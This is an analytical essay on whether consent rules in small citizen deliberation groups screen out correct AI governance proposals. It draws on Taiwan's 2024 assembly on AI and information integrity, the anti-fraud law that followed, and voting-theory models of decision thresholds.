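# Does consent-based small-group deliberation filter out correct but unpopular AI governance options?

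## What the consent rule is, and what it would mean to filter out a correct option

In consent-based deliberation, a proposal goes forward unless someone in the group says they cannot live with it. Some organisers of public consultations on AI governance (the laws, standards and institutions that guide how people build and use AI) use this method. They divide citizens into small groups, usually of about ten people, and pass on only the proposals that everyone in a group can live with, as at a 2024 assembly in Taiwan on AI and information integrity. The method plainly favours proposals that nobody minds, but it is harder to establish whether it also removes correct ones.

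Suppose ten people at such a table discuss a rule that would require AI companies to get a government licence before they train their largest models. Nine favour it. The tenth, who runs a small software firm, expects licensing to let a few big companies dominate the market and cannot live with it. Under consent, that one objection blocks the proposal. Whether it has filtered out a good rule or prevented a bad one depends on whether the nine were right about licensing.

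### The decision rules

Sociocracy For All, an organisation that teaches groups to govern themselves by consent, explains that a facilitator asks "Do you object?" rather than "Do you agree?". People have a "range of tolerance" between what they would choose and what they would refuse. For example, a vegetarian who never cooks Brussels sprouts may still eat them if served them, but will object to meat. These ranges overlap much more than first choices do, so a group that looks for the overlap can decide more things.

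Consensus, in the strict sense, means that everyone agrees. Practitioners use the word more loosely, and two of their definitions are tests of consent. Seeds for Change's guide *Consensus Decision Making* defines consensus as a search for solutions that everyone actively supports "or at least can live with". Van den Bossche's *In search of consensus on WTO consensus decision making* cites the World Trade Organization's definition, under which consensus exists if no member present formally objects.

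Internet engineers use a looser rule called rough consensus. According to *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014), the chair of a working group may declare rough consensus once the group has properly considered and answered an objection, even if the objector is still unhappy. In the licensing example, the outcome would then depend on whether the nine had an answer to the worry about small firms, such as an exemption for firms below a certain size.

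A majority rule requires more than half the votes, and a supermajority rule requires a higher share, such as 80%. If nine people in a group of ten support the licence, it passes under either rule. A secret ballot is a way of collecting votes, and organisers can combine it with any threshold. If they combine it with the consent rule and add a box marked "I cannot live with this", the tenth person can stop the licence without defending the objection to the other nine, who then do not find out what they would have to change.

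A second case separates the rules further. Two people like a proposal, eight are indifferent and nobody minds it.

| Rule | Test | Nine in favour, one cannot live with it | Two in favour, eight indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | More than half of those present vote for it | Passes | Fails |
| Supermajority | At least 80% of those present vote for it | Passes | Fails |
| Consensus | Everyone agrees | Fails | Fails |
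| Consent | Nobody says they cannot live with it | Fails | Passes |
| Rough consensus | The chair finds that the group has answered every objection | Passes if the group has a good answer | Doubtful, since Resnick also wants active support |

The table is based on two quantities. The supporter share, *s*, is the share of the population that favours an option, and the objector share, *q*, is the share that could not live with it. Consent depends on *q* alone. An unpopular option, one with a small *s*, can pass if *q* is close to zero, while an option with an *s* of 90% can fail if some of the remaining 10% could not live with it. Drastic options, which depart far from the status quo, are not necessarily unpopular. A ban on some use of AI may be popular, and a small amendment to a technical standard may be unpopular.

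In practice, an objection counts only if somebody voices it. The sociologist Christoph Haug observed about 200 meetings, mostly of European activists. In openDemocracy's *Assembly publics and the problem of hegemony in consensus decision-making*, he reports that facilitators often asked whether anyone "cannot live with this decision", a practice he calls "hasty consensus". Dissenters get a moment to speak, but the wording discourages them from speaking unless they have a really big problem, and the silence that follows is often short. Philippe Urfalino, in an interview with La Vie des idées, describes consent as ranging from approval that people do not wish to state to opposition that they cannot state.

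Krick (2017), in *The Myth of Effective Veto Power under the Rule of Consensus*, goes further and denies that each member of such a body has a working veto. Objecting late breaks the group's norms, so powerful members and social outsiders do it more readily than others. If the group can fall back on a majority vote, an objector cannot stop the decision at all. Most of Krick's examples are bodies whose members must keep working together, such as the World Trade Organization and the Council of the EU. Strangers who meet for a day have less to lose by objecting, though they may also feel less entitled to object. If Krick's account holds for them, the consent rule removes fewer options than its wording implies, and which ones it removes depends partly on who is comfortable objecting.

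Sociocracy requires objectors to give reasons to think that the proposal would harm the group's aim, a safeguard that public consultations usually lack. A worker in a co-operative that exists to bake healthy bread can object to selling frozen products, but not merely because they dislike the idea. Members must either consent or object and may not abstain, according to Sociocracy For All's *The Difference Between Whole-Group Consensus and Dynamic Governance/Sociocracy*. Ten members of the public share no aim as definite as a bakery's, so each is likely to interpret "cannot live with" in their own way.

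### The advantage of the status quo

When the licensing rule fails, companies keep training large models without a licence, even though nobody in the group has consented to that. Perhaps four of the ten members could not live with it, but the facilitator never asks them, because the existing arrangement is not a proposal. One objector can therefore block the change even if nine members object to leaving things as they are.

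Requiring consent for the status quo as well is a remedy only if at least one option passes. If every option fails, the group still ends up with one of them, against somebody's will. Rae (1975) concluded in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* that neither unanimity nor a universal right of consent is possible.

Supermajority rules have the same bias in a milder form. Schwartzberg notes in *Counting the Many* that people who lose under these rules often complain about this bias. In an interview with CMC Forum, she gave the example of the Equal Rights Amendment to the US Constitution, which she thinks would have done much good but which the supermajority requirement blocked. She also thinks such requirements have kept plenty of bad legislation from reaching a vote.

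So the bias can be a merit. *The Epistemic Value of Democratic Deliberation* (David Estlund and Hélène Landemore, 2018) uses the film *12 Angry Men* as a model of good deliberation. One juror holds out against a guilty verdict, the others re-examine the knife and the eyewitness's testimony, and all twelve vote to acquit. A jury that needed only a majority would have convicted on the first ballot. Unanimity let one juror block a conviction, but a minority that is right to support a proposal has to win over everyone else.

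### Where an option can disappear

Imagine that a consultation ends with a list of twenty recommendations and licensing is not on it. An option can drop out at any of five points:

1. The organisers leave it off the agenda, or frame the question so that it does not count as an answer.
2. Nobody at any table voices it.
3. Somebody at the table says they cannot live with it.
4. Staff or software merge the proposals of many tables, and it goes missing or loses its substance in the rewording.
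5. The participants reject it in a final vote.

Of the items on the list, only an objection raised during deliberation is an effect of the consent rule. The others could happen just as well under majority rule, so the final recommendations are poor evidence about consent, even if they look cautious. To blame the rule, a researcher needs a record of what people proposed, who objected, and what then happened to each proposal.

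Schwartzberg told CMC Forum that legislation likely to fail under a supermajority requirement never comes to the floor. People who foresee an objection under a consent rule may likewise keep a proposal to themselves, and even a good record of the discussion would then miss it. Detecting this would require comparing similar groups that discuss the same question under different rules, and counting what they propose as well as what they pass.

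Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, sums up the consent test as "This, we can live with" and presents it as a way to set an agenda, separate from writing the law. A ministry or parliament can still take up an option that failed the test, but without the public backing that the surviving options carry.

### What "correct" can mean

A correct option is one that is best by a standard independent of the vote. Writers on deliberation have at least three such standards in mind, and different evidence is relevant to each.

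Logic puzzles have known answers, and so do some factual questions in AI policy, such as whether a given watermark survives cropping. Experimenters can give a group such a question, note who has the right answer at the start, and count how often the group fails to adopt it. Estlund and Landemore cite small laboratory studies in which groups that deliberated more solved problems faster and better. This evidence is easy to interpret but narrow, because people usually recognise the solution to a puzzle once they see it, and a group has no comparable demonstration to offer a member who cannot live with licensing.

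Other options prove right in retrospect. For example, a group rejects a precaution, the accident happens, and the precaution then looks obvious. Such cases involve real decisions with real stakes, but nobody sees how the rejected option would have turned out, and people remember the rejected ideas that proved right and forget the ones that deserved rejection. A fairer test would start with every proposal a group rejected and track what happened afterward.

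People also call an option morally correct when they think justice requires it. Schwartzberg's verdict on the Equal Rights Amendment is at least partly a judgment of this kind, and so is the claim that no state should let a machine decide to kill, whatever a small group thinks. Experiments can't settle such claims, but one can argue for them from premises their opponents share, then check whether a decision rule tends to block reforms for which such an argument is strong. Later public approval adds little evidence, since it shows only that the option became popular.

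Because all of these are hard to apply, researchers often measure something related, such as how much participants learned or how well they justified their views. Estlund and Landemore write that better-informed people are presumably more likely to be right, though there is no guarantee.

They think that whether a group's agreement is a sign of correctness depends on the task. In problem-solving, unanimity can be a sign that an answer is correct, because it suggests that nobody can come up with a better idea. In prediction, unanimity has almost no value as a condition for ending the discussion, and a group whose members hold several equally plausible models does better to keep the models separate and combine the forecasts. Much of AI governance is prediction. The merit of a licence depends on what future AI models will be able to do and how companies will respond, so ten people being able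 to live with a proposal is weak evidence that it will work.

### Whether any standard exists apart from a fair procedure

All of this assumes that a political option can be correct before anyone has decided on it. Some people deny this because they think people disagree for good reasons about what is valuable, nobody can say with authority who is right, and the most one can ask of a decision is that the procedure was fair. If they are right, the nine people at the table can complain only that the procedure gave one person too much power, not that they lost the right answer.

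Peter (2008), in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, defends a more careful position. She holds that a decision's legitimacy, or whether it binds people who disagree with it, depends on no standard outside the procedure. She borrows her terms from the philosopher John Rawls. A criminal trial is imperfect procedural justice, because the court tries to establish whether the accused committed the crime and sometimes gets it wrong. In pure procedural justice, such as a fair bet, no outside standard defines the right result, so any result of the fair procedure is just. Peter models democratic legitimacy on the pure case, but adds that the discussion must treat people fairly as sources of knowledge as well as equally in political terms. She argues that respecting people with different values means letting them take part in judging outcomes, which a theory that fixes the ideal outcome beforehand fails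 to do. She also thinks that theories built around the correct answer tend to dismiss lasting dissent as error, when it may reveal something the group has not understood.

Epistemic democrats, who value democracy at least partly because it tends to reach good decisions, have several replies. Estlund and Landemore point out that if fairness meant only an equal chance of influencing the result, a coin flip would do as well as a vote. This counts against relying on fairness alone, but not against Peter, who also requires an exchange of views. Their stronger objection to Peter, which they credit to Jürgen Habermas, is that people would not exchange reasons unless they believed there was something to figure out. Finally, someone who thinks that no political question has a right answer must also think there is no right answer to whether a society ought to be democratic, or whether it may wage a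 war of conquest.

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund concedes that the doubts are serious, including the worry that talk of right answers leads to rule by a wise elite. His theory separates a decision's correctness from its authority. A democratic decision binds people because it comes from a procedure that is fair and tends to do better than chance, even though any particular decision may be wrong. On this account, the ten people could have been entitled to drop licensing and still mistaken to do so. Asking whether consent filters out correct options makes sense only if something like this is possible.

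Showing that a procedure tends to reach right answers seems to require knowing the answers already, in which case the procedure looks unnecessary. Epistemic democrats respond by testing procedures on questions whose answers are not in dispute and cautiously extending the results to questions whose answers are. Estlund's benchmark is the avoidance of disasters such as famine, epidemic, economic collapse and genocide. Critics reasonably doubt that success in the easy cases carries over to the contested ones. Still, the tenth person and the other nine can disagree about licensing and agree that an AI-assisted epidemic would be a disaster, which gives them a standard independent of their deliberation for judging the decision later.

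## The 2024 Taiwan assembly on AI and information integrity

On 23 March 2024, 447 people in Taiwan spent an afternoon in 44 online groups discussing how large platforms such as Facebook should handle false and AI-generated content. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, has since said that a consent rule kept the most drastic proposals from advancing beyond the groups. The ministry's report describes a different procedure with no such rule.

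According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*, the government texted 200,000 random mobile numbers and got 1,760 valid responses, a rate below 1%. The organisers, a team at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University working with Stanford University, chose participants from the respondents to match the population by sex, age and region. The participants deliberated in small groups, 12 made up of people who work in digital industries and 32 of other citizens.

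Participants received a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal and watched two short videos. They then discussed whether platforms should regulate themselves or the government should supervise them more closely, and how platforms should use AI against misinformation. Stanford's software ran the groups in place of a human chair. It timed the speakers, prompted quiet people to talk and transcribed the discussion.

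### Tang's account

In a talk at St Antony's College, Oxford, in May 2026, Tang said that the tables had only one rule, which was to find something that everyone could live with. Tang called this "Consent, if not consensus" and said it means that "the most drastic proposals never rise above the table level". Tang gave three examples of ideas that did rise:

- Platforms label every advertisement with a warning until somebody accountable signs it digitally.
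- If a person loses money to an unsigned advertisement they never asked to see, the platform is liable for the whole loss.
- If a foreign platform ignores these rules, Taiwan slows its video traffic by 1% for each day it does so, and restores full speed once the platform agrees to check who its advertisers are.

According to Tang, all three passed a final vote. More than 85% of the participants were happy with the bundle, and the rest said they could live with it.

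Tang has also described the table rule differently. In one version, participants had to convince the nine others at their table, which is closer to consensus. In another, an idea had to resonate "sufficiently" with the group, which could mean almost any threshold. An idea that few people like but nobody minds would get through only if participants merely had to be able to live with it.

Tang says that between the room discussions and the vote, a language model combined 45 ideas from 45 rooms into one package (the ministry counted 44 rooms). Tang elsewhere identifies the model as TAIDE, which was developed in Taiwan. If each room sent forward only one idea, as these numbers suggest, its second-best idea was dropped even if nobody in the room objected to it. Voting on a package also hides what people thought of its parts. Someone who disliked slowing a platform's traffic may have accepted it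 to get the signed advertisements.

### The ministry's account

The ministry calls the event a deliberative poll, a method in which a random sample answers the same private survey before and after discussion and no group has to reach a decision. Participants rated a set list of options from 0 to 10. Each table made only one choice together, which was a pair of questions for a panel of experts. The ministry reports no consent rule at the tables, no vote on a package and no question about what people could live with. Liu (2024), in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, also lists the decision method as an opinion survey. Even Tang's website, audreyt.pages.dev, calls the event a "Deliberative Poll on Deepfake Regulation", though it also lists the three measures and the 85%.

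Records from the following weeks partly support Tang's account. Four days after the event, Tang told Stanford researchers that participants favoured digital signatures for advertisements and more oversight of large platforms, according to a transcript on archive.tw (2024). The ministry's first summary, *The moda hosts online citizens' deliberative assembly*, mentions penalties, enforcement and "reliable verification mechanisms", but only as general aims.

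On 17 April, Tang presented the results to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The transcript, published as the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*, has Tang asking the companies to respond to three points with "overwhelming support":

- marking AI-generated content and citing its sources
- temporarily suspending accounts that persistently post deceptive content
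- adding watermarks or similar signs of origin to AI-made images and video

Tang did not raise slower traffic or liability for victims' losses, though two of the companies in the meeting stood to bear the cost. The omission is only weak evidence that participants had not endorsed those measures, because Tang told the companies that the meeting was not regulatory and that talks about regulation would follow.

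The questions for the experts may explain part of the discrepancy. The ministry condensed them into ten concerns, including how to enforce penalties against foreign companies and whether fines would be lower than the profits from breaking the rules. Slowing a platform's traffic would address the concern about enforcement, and full liability the one about fines. Participants could easily have suggested both while working out what to ask, and Tang may later have described the choice of questions as a choice of proposals.

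The 85% figure is harder to trace. Tang may have been referring to one of two results from the ministry's survey, in which 85.3% agreed that platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity and 85.5% supported large fines. Or the organisers may have held a separate vote that the ministry left out of its report. Tang has described organisers preparing a "slate" of ideas during the conversation and reading it back to participants and experts, which would fit an informal vote.

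No record found in English or Chinese settles the matter. The available Chinese-language government documents cover the later anti-fraud law and counts of scam advertisements, not what happened at the tables. The ministry's report is the safer guide to the procedure because it was written while the anti-fraud law was still a draft and describes the method in detail. If the report is right, the assembly did not test the consent rule.

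### How opinions changed

The ministry's survey shows how support for some fairly drastic options changed when people discussed them and then answered in private. Both rounds were completed by 436 people, and a rating of 6 or more counted as support. The ministry gives the later figure and the change, from which the earlier figure can be calculated.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after | Change in points |
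|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms must disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 83.1% | 55.6% | −27.5 |
| Platforms show users educational messages about misinformation | 92.0% | 82.7% | −9.3 |
| Platforms offer an easy channel for reports and appeals | 90.3% | 81.9% | −8.4 |
| Government suspends AI systems that breach integrity standards until they are corrected | 90.4% | 83.5% | −6.9 |
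| Government imposes large fines on platforms whose misuse of AI harms information integrity | 89.9% | 85.5% | −4.4 |
| Platforms detect AI-made content | about 86% | 89% | +2.6 |

The ministry concludes that participants became cautious rather than extreme. Support fell for 14 of the 16 proposals for which it reports a change. But participants did not turn against drastic measures in particular. The mild proposals for educational messages and a complaints channel lost more support than fines or the suspension of AI systems. After the discussion, more than four in five participants still wanted the government to be able to take the drastic step of switching off an offending AI system.

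Compulsory disclosure of algorithms lost about three times as much support as any other proposal, and the ministry does not explain why. Perhaps the briefing or the experts persuaded people that disclosure would help scammers evade detection or would expose trade secrets. A drop this much larger than the others could also be due to an error in the survey or the report. If the drop is real, the choice of decision rule matters a good deal, because disclosure would have reached an 80% supermajority before the discussion but not afterward, and a simple majority both times.

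None of these figures shows what a consent rule would have done, because they measure the share of supporters and consent depends on the share of objectors. Someone who moved from 6 to 5 stopped counting as a supporter without becoming an opponent, and the ministry does not publish how many people gave each proposal a low rating. Even someone who rated a proposal 0 might have been willing to accept it if it passed.

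The ratings also did not force people to choose between options. Primary responsibility was assigned to platforms by 85.3% of participants and to the government by 86.2%, so at least 71.5% agreed with both statements, even though only one party can have primary responsibility. Participants might have been much less accommodating if they had had to agree on a single policy.

It is also unclear what caused the changes. The ministry reports no control group, meaning a similar sample that answered both surveys without taking part, so it cannot separate the effect of discussion from that of the briefing, the experts or simply answering twice. Proposals that start near 90% support also have far more room to fall than to rise. The organisers had written the options in advance, so the survey could not measure changes in support for ideas they had left out, such as a licence for training large models,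 even if people often raised them at the tables.

The participants were also unusually well educated. About 88% had a college or postgraduate degree, and 93% used a computer or the internet for work, compared with 54% of employees nationally. The ministry adjusted its results for sex, age and region but not for education. People who work with computers may see more practical difficulties in a proposal like algorithm disclosure. If so, more typical participants would have changed their minds less.

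### The law that followed

After the assembly, the package took somewhat longer to become law than the two months Tang cited to the Oxford audience. The Cabinet approved the anti-fraud bills on 9 May 2024, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024), and the legislature passed the main one on 12 July, as Chung (2024) reported in *Legislature passes fraud prevention bill third reading*. In another account, Tang says the electronic signature law was amended in May and the anti-fraud act followed in July.

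The government was working on these measures before the assembly met. In September 2023 it approved rules letting police penalise platforms over fake investment advertisements, the Taipei Times (2023) reported. When Tang spoke to the Stanford researchers four days after the assembly, the signature amendment was already in the legislature, and Tang said the ministry was going to introduce compulsory signatures for advertisers. Participants who backed signed advertisements were therefore supporting government policy. The assembly may have made the law easier to pass, but it was probably not the source of the idea.

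The law firm Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms' Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan* describes the provisions of the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act. The Act is weaker than two of the three ideas in Tang's account and stronger than the third.

Platforms must verify who places and pays for each advertisement and disclose this to users. They can use a digital signature for verification, but a one-time password or a bank-account check may also be enough, depending on the risk. Unsigned advertisements do not get a warning label. Advertisements that use a deepfake of a person must disclose this.

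Platform liability under the act is narrower than in Tang's version. A platform may share liability with the advertiser if it learns of a suspected scam, or receives an official notice about one, and then fails to do what the act requires, which includes removing or blocking the advertisement within 24 hours. Showing victims an unsigned advertisement does not by itself make the platform liable for their losses.

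The act's sanctions go further than 1% a day. For serious or persistent violations, the government may restrict a platform's traffic, disable its domain name or block access to it. These powers were still largely theoretical in mid-2025, when the ministry had not yet defined a severe violation. The fines it did impose on Meta were small for a company of that size: NT$1 million in May 2025 over two advertisements that did not identify the advertiser and funder, and NT$2.5 million (about US$82,000) in August for leaving false advertisements up too long, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

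### The reported 94% fall in scam advertisements

Tang, citing official sources, says that deepfake investment scams were down by more than 94% throughout 2025. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' reports to the legislature contain similar figures, but not that one. The ministry has scanned advertising platforms for likely scams since December 2023. The first results below come from its March 2025 report, *數位發展部業務概況報告* (2025), and the later ones from the October edition.

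| Advertisements found per week | Worst week of 2024 | Average, January 2025 | Average reported in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk investment advertisements | 77,484 | 5,282 (−93%) | 837 (−99%) |
| Advertisements impersonating someone | 38,139 | 902 (−98%) | 1,685 (−96%) |

A fall of 94% is plausible, but the ministry calculated it by comparing an average week with the single worst one. The fall from a typical week in early 2024 would be smaller. The ministry's scans also miss scams they do not recognise, and scammers have good reason to change their methods.

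The timing casts some doubt on the claim that the law caused the fall. According to Winkler Partners, the duty to verify and disclose advertisers' identities took effect on 1 January 2025. By the end of that month, both counts were already more than 90% below their peaks. Platforms may have prepared early or responded to other parts of the act. The ministry partly credited its AI scanning for the fall, according to a June report in the Taipei Times (2025).

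Other indicators improved less or not at all. Reported investment fraud fell by about half, from 186 cases a day to 90, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan sees 48% drop in investment fraud cases* (2025). Reports of suspected scams under the financial regulator's scheme with Meta and Google rose by 7.1% in the first five months of 2025, according to the journalist 陳 (2025), although greater vigilance may partly explain the rise. Police complained to Taiwan News of an "endless loop" in which Meta removed scams only after being told about them. The ministry was still asking for the removal of more than 10,000 scam messages a month in 2025, although Tang wrote in AI Frontiers' *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025) that the scam advertisements "were gone" by then.

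Scam advertisements almost certainly became much rarer, and the law probably helped. That counts in favour of the measures the government adopted, but it is not evidence either way on whether the discussion groups rejected a better option.

### Whether the tables filtered out drastic proposals

Tang's remark about drastic proposals seems more like a deduction from the rule than an observation. Tang did not name a proposal that failed, and no list of rejected table proposals has been found. The examples Tang did give, if both passed, show that the rule let through at least some drastic options. One was to deliberately degrade a video service that millions of people use, a drastic step for a government that prides itself on a free internet. The other was to make a platform repay every victim in full.

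Tang may have had something more extreme in mind, such as blocking a platform altogether. In one account, Tang says the group that proposed slowing TikTok's videos wanted to do so "without fully censoring them", which suggests that it had considered a harsher measure for comparison. But the legislature gave the government the power to block platforms, so if a group did reject blocking, that did not keep the option out of the law.

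The proposal to slow traffic could plausibly survive a consent rule because the companies it would penalize did not take part in the discussions, and users would notice nothing unless a platform defied the law. Even a drastic proposal could therefore draw objections from only a small share of participants. A measure that burdened the participants themselves, such as an identity check for everyone who posts online, would be a harder test of the consent rule.

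Going by Tang's figures, more ideas may have been lost after the small-group discussions than during them. About 45 ideas made it through the small groups, and Tang's website lists three final measures. The language model may have merged many of the others into those three or dropped them, and in either case the consent rule was not responsible. Stanford's software transcribed the discussions live. If the transcripts still exist, they could show which proposals met an objection and which ones the model left out.

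## What voting theory predicts

A simple model can show how a consent rule would affect a proposal under stated assumptions, which the Taiwanese records do not show. Suppose organisers fill tables of ten at random from a population in which 25% could not live with a licence for training large AI models. A table passes the licence only if all ten members come from the other 75%, which happens at about one table in 18.

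### The chance that one table consents

If a share *q* of the population strongly objects to an option, the chance that ten randomly chosen people include no objector is (1 − *q*)¹⁰. This is about 60% if *q* is 5%, 35% if *q* is 10%, 5.6% if *q* is 25% and 0.6% if *q* is 40%. An option has an even chance of passing when just under 7% of the population objects.

This formula does not depend on the number of supporters. Suppose 60% of people favour the licence and 25% could not live with it. It would pass by consent at 5.6% of tables, but at about 63% if the rule required at least six votes out of ten. Now suppose 10% favour a standard form for reporting AI accidents, 5% could not live with it and the rest do not care. It would pass by consent at 60% of tables, but at about one table in 7,000 under the six-vote rule.

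So consent ranks these two options in the opposite order from majority rule. Which kind of option is more common in AI governance depends on what share of people actually object to each one, which opinion surveys can measure.

If the organisers do not put the accident form on the agenda, someone at the table has to propose it, so it can pass only if the table has at least one supporter and no objectors. The chance of that is (1 − *q*)¹⁰ − (1 − *q* − *s*)¹⁰, where *s* is the supporter share and the subtracted term is the chance that all ten members are indifferent. The accident form's chance of passing drops from 60% to 40%. The licence's chance hardly changes, because a table of ten with no objectors will almost certainly include a supporter.

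### One table, most tables or every table

If 5% favour an option and 25% could not live with it, a given table has a 2.8% chance of raising and passing it. In an event with 44 tables, like Taiwan's, the chance that at least one table does so is about 71%. Whether the consent rule removes an option with few supporters and many objectors therefore depends heavily on how many tables have to agree.

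The figures below assume that the organisers put the same option to all 44 tables.

| Objector share | A given table passes it | At least one of 44 passes it | Most of the 44 pass it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | Almost certain | 88% |
| 10% | 35% | Almost certain | 1% |
| 25% | 5.6% | 92% | Almost never |
| 40% | 0.6% | 23% | Almost never |

If an option needs the agreement of only one table, it has some chance of surviving even when 40% of people could not live with it. If most tables must agree, its chance of surviving drops sharply at an objector share of about 7%. If every table must agree, any one of the 440 participants can veto it, so an option that only 1% of people could not live with would survive about 1% of the time.

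The need for a supporter also matters more when most tables must agree. The accident form has an 88% chance of passing if the organisers ask every table about it, but only a 7% chance if participants at most tables have to raise it themselves. Organisers who want to hear about obscure options can avoid this loss by giving every table the same list.

In Tang's account of the Taiwan assembly, an option needed the consent of only one room, but each room sent up only one idea. The model leaves out this competition between acceptable options.

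### Objections that cluster and objections that change

The model assumes that members object independently of one another. Seating can break this assumption by concentrating objectors at the same tables, where their vetoes overlap. The Taiwan assembly had 12 tables of people from digital industries and 32 of other citizens. Suppose that 60% of the industry participants and 12% of the others could not live with the licence. The overall share of objectors is still about 25%, but about nine of the citizens' tables would pass the licence, whereas the basic model predicts two or three passes in the whole event.

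Careful balancing has the opposite effect. If organisers matched every table to the makeup of the population, each table would have two or three objectors to the licence, and no table would pass it. Well-mixed tables are usually considered good practice in public deliberation, so organisers who also use a consent rule may be making that rule much stricter than they realise.

The model also treats objections as fixed. If each objector has a 50% chance of dropping the objection, the effective objector share for the licence falls from 25% to 12.5%, and its chance of passing at a table rises from 5.6% to 26%. These figures are the same whether objectors are persuaded or just keep quiet, which Haug's account of hasty consensus suggests they might do. A group can also amend the licence to exempt small firms, but it then passes a different proposal with its own objector share.

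### Two kinds of error

So far, nothing in the model depends on whether an option is correct. Now suppose that each of the ten people has a 70% chance of judging a proposed change correctly, independently of the others, and votes accordingly. The group can err by rejecting a change that is right or adopting one that is wrong.

| Rule | Adopts a right change | Adopts a wrong change |
|---|---|---|
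| Six votes of ten | 85% | 4.7% |
| Nine votes of ten | 15% | 0.01% |
| All ten votes | 2.8% | 0.0006% |

Unanimity nearly eliminates wrong changes, but it also rejects 97% of the right ones. The consent rule can be less strict, because people can think a change is mistaken and still tolerate it. If each person had a 5% chance of strongly objecting to a right change and a 30% chance of strongly objecting to a wrong one, consent would adopt 60% of right changes and 2.8% of wrong ones. This advantage depends on strong objections reflecting real faults in a proposal, and it disappears if they mostly reflect who would lose money.

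The best number of votes to require depends on how much harm comes from adopting a wrong proposal and from rejecting a right one. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) derive this number from the members' accuracy and a ratio: the share of proposals that are wrong times the loss from adopting one, divided by the share that are right times the gain from adopting one. For ten people who are right 70% of the time, requiring six votes is best if the ratio is between 1 and about 5, and requiring eight is best if it is between about 30 and 160. Unanimity is best only if the ratio exceeds (7/3)⁸, or about 879.

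If right and wrong proposals are equally common, requiring everybody's agreement is reasonable only when a wrong proposal would do at least 879 times as much harm as a right one would do good. If nine out of ten proposals are wrong, 98 times is enough. A proposal to let an AI model launch missiles without human approval could plausibly meet this standard, since one mistake might kill millions of people, while rejecting a sound version would sacrifice some speed.

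If the proposal is instead an emergency procedure for shutting down an AI model that has begun copying itself onto other companies' servers, the status quo is the dangerous choice. The same ten people under the same rule would reject a correct shutdown procedure 97% of the time. A strict rule makes policy harder to change, so whether it reduces the risk from AI depends on what happens when the group can't agree.

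The two errors also depend on how an event combines its tables' decisions. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) compares requiring two reviewers to both approve a project with letting either approve it alone. If each reviewer is right 70% of the time, requiring both approvals adopts 49% of good projects and 9% of bad ones, while requiring only one adopts 91% of good projects and 51% of bad ones.

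The same reasoning applies to an event with 44 tables where one table's approval is enough to adopt a change. If each table requires unanimity, the event adopts a right change 72% of the time and a wrong one about 0.03% of the time. If each table needs only six votes, at least one table approves a wrong change 88% of the time. So a strict rule within tables works rather well with a lenient rule between them, as long as people's mistakes are independent.

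### Condorcet's jury theorem

Independence also makes large majorities look reliable in theory. The French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to pick the correct one of two options, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the voters to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. If each of the 447 participants in Taiwan had been right 55% of the time, a simple majority would have been right about 98% of the time, compared with 63% for a majority of eleven such people.

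If the premises of Condorcet's jury theorem held, correct options would rarely be unpopular, because most people in a large population would favour them. An option can be both correct and unpopular only if most people are mistaken about it, and in that case adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. A group that decides by consent can still adopt the correct option if the mistaken majority is willing to tolerate it.

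The premises are rarely all true at once. Participants who watch the same videos and read the same briefing will tend to make the same mistake if the briefing is misleading. A secret ballot stops them from influencing each other, but their mistakes will still be correlated because they saw the same evidence. According to the encyclopedia, judgments may be independent once we take the shared evidence as given, but sometimes that evidence is misleading, and then each person is more likely to be wrong than right. If the briefing misleads most people on one question in ten, the majority will be wrong on about one question in ten, however large the group is.

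Shared errors also weaken the argument for a strict rule within tables and a lenient one between them. The 44 tables provide 44 separate checks only if they do not all rely on the same bad briefing. If the briefing leaves out a good option or hides a fault in another, every table may miss it.

Information is also lost when tables report separately. *Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems* (2021) points out that Condorcet's theorem applies to one direct vote, not to subgroups whose results are then combined. Under the consent rule, a table with nine supporters and one objector reports the same result as a table with ten objectors. Organisers could distinguish the two by recording the numbers on each side, even if they still let one objector block a proposal.

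### The case for unanimity, and Rae's reply

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued for unanimity without assuming that anyone's judgment is accurate. In a chapter of their 1962 book, published online by Econlib as *The Rule of Unanimity*, they ask what rule a person would choose before knowing which side they will be on in later decisions. Under any rule short of unanimity, that person may end up in a minority that has to bear the costs of other people's choices. Buchanan and Tullock call these external costs, and only unanimity reduces them to zero.

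They do not think this would block every change that hurts somebody, because the people who gain can compensate those who lose. If a factory's smoke does its neighbours more damage than a filter would cost, the neighbours can pay for the filter and everyone can agree to it. They conclude that if no such deal is possible even when bargaining costs nothing, the harm is "only apparent and not real". In the licensing example, the nine supporters could offer the software firm an exemption or pay its licensing costs.

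Bargaining takes time and effort, however, and a person whose agreement is essential can hold out for a better deal. Buchanan and Tullock therefore accept that rational people would choose a less demanding rule for many decisions. In another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making* (Econlib), they observe that if the burden of bargaining were all that mattered, the most efficient rule would be dictatorship. Small public consultations also limit what participants can bargain with. Ten strangers meeting for an afternoon with no budget can reword a proposal but cannot pay anyone compensation, so the group has the veto without much of the bargaining that is supposed to make it harmless.

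The political scientist Douglas Rae replied in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice* (1969) that being stuck with an unwanted status quo also harms people. In his account, a committee can disappoint a member by rejecting a proposal the member supports or by imposing one the member opposes. A unanimity rule prevents the committee from imposing proposals that members oppose, but it means the committee very often rejects proposals that members support.

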